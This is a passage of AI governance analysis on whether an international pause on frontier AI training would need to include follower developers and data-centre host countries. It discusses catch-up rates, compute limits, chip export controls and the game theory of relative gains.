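The simple calculation assumes that followers keep improving at the same rate when the leaders stop. That is doubtful for developers that learn from the leaders' work. Fugu would lose its main source of improvement at once, while a developer that distils stronger models would slow down more gradually as it caught up with them.

Followers' dependence on the leaders would limit their catching up much more in a long pause than in a short one, because those a year behind would at first still have a year of existing advances to learn from. Suppose a developer starts at half speed and its speed falls in proportion to the remaining gap. After a six-month pause, it would be about 9.3 months behind, almost the same as in the simple calculation. After two years, it would be 4.4 months behind, whereas in the simple calculation it would be level with the leaders.

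Other effects might speed followers up. If American laboratories trained fewer models, cloud companies would have chips to rent, and some researchers might prefer a job in Paris to waiting in San Francisco. Investors could follow them. MBZUAI already recruits in Silicon Valley, so researchers could realistically move.

The agreement's wording would also matter, because a ban on training stronger models would not necessarily stop companies from publishing the weights of models they already have. If Moonshot published the promised weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro during a pause, for example, followers would immediately have a much better base model. A ban on both training and release would better protect the leaders' position, but it would deprive other countries of models they had expected to use.

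### When an agreement would have to include followers

Whether followers need to join depends mainly on what the two powers are trying to prevent. If they only want to stop racing each other, a follower a year behind can stay outside for several months without changing much. If they want to keep anyone from building AI above a certain level of danger, they need every developer that could build it before the agreement ends to join. A three-year pause would therefore have to include developers that a six-month pause could leave out.

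Countries that host data centres might have to join an agreement restricting training before countries that develop models do. Chinese laboratories have already used Nvidia chips outside China, and an American company could also try to move a restricted training run abroad. Computing sites in the UAE and Norway would then matter even if those countries' own models were years behind.

A limit on training compute would avoid naming countries. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations and Mistral tripled its training compute each year, it would reach the limit in about a year and a half, since Large 4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵. But developers learn to achieve more with the same compute, so the limit would have to fall over time to keep capability at the same level.

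The United States might try to control followers by restricting chip exports, without asking them to sign anything. This could restrain companies that need thousands of new Nvidia chips, but it would do less about chips already installed. China would also have to trust the United States to enforce the restrictions against its own allies. It could reasonably ask that those allies make commitments of their own, with inspections.

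Many of them would first have to create the legal means to keep such commitments. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions they studied across twenty jurisdictions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated, and almost none of the public evaluation bodies could act on what they found. Schwab and colleagues think middle powers are better placed to build the practical systems that support international agreements than to write treaties that bind frontier laboratories. An agreement could use that ability, for example by having evaluators from several countries check both powers' compliance.

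The size of the shared danger may matter more than any of these arrangements. Lieshout's point about the alternative to a deal applies here. If both powers believed that an unrestrained race could end in disaster, the gains from slowing down might be 10 and 11 instead of 4 and 5. With the same *r* of 0.9, the state that gained less would accept a deal even with no third state to consider, because 10 − 0.9 × 11 is still positive, at 0.1.

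Snidal reached the related conclusion that relative gains matter much less unless the situation is already a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does. A government faces such a dilemma if it thinks it could safely race ahead while its rival pauses. A government that expects its own runaway AI to be as dangerous as its rival's does not face one, and would need much less reassurance about developers in Paris or Abu Dhabi before agreeing to slow down.
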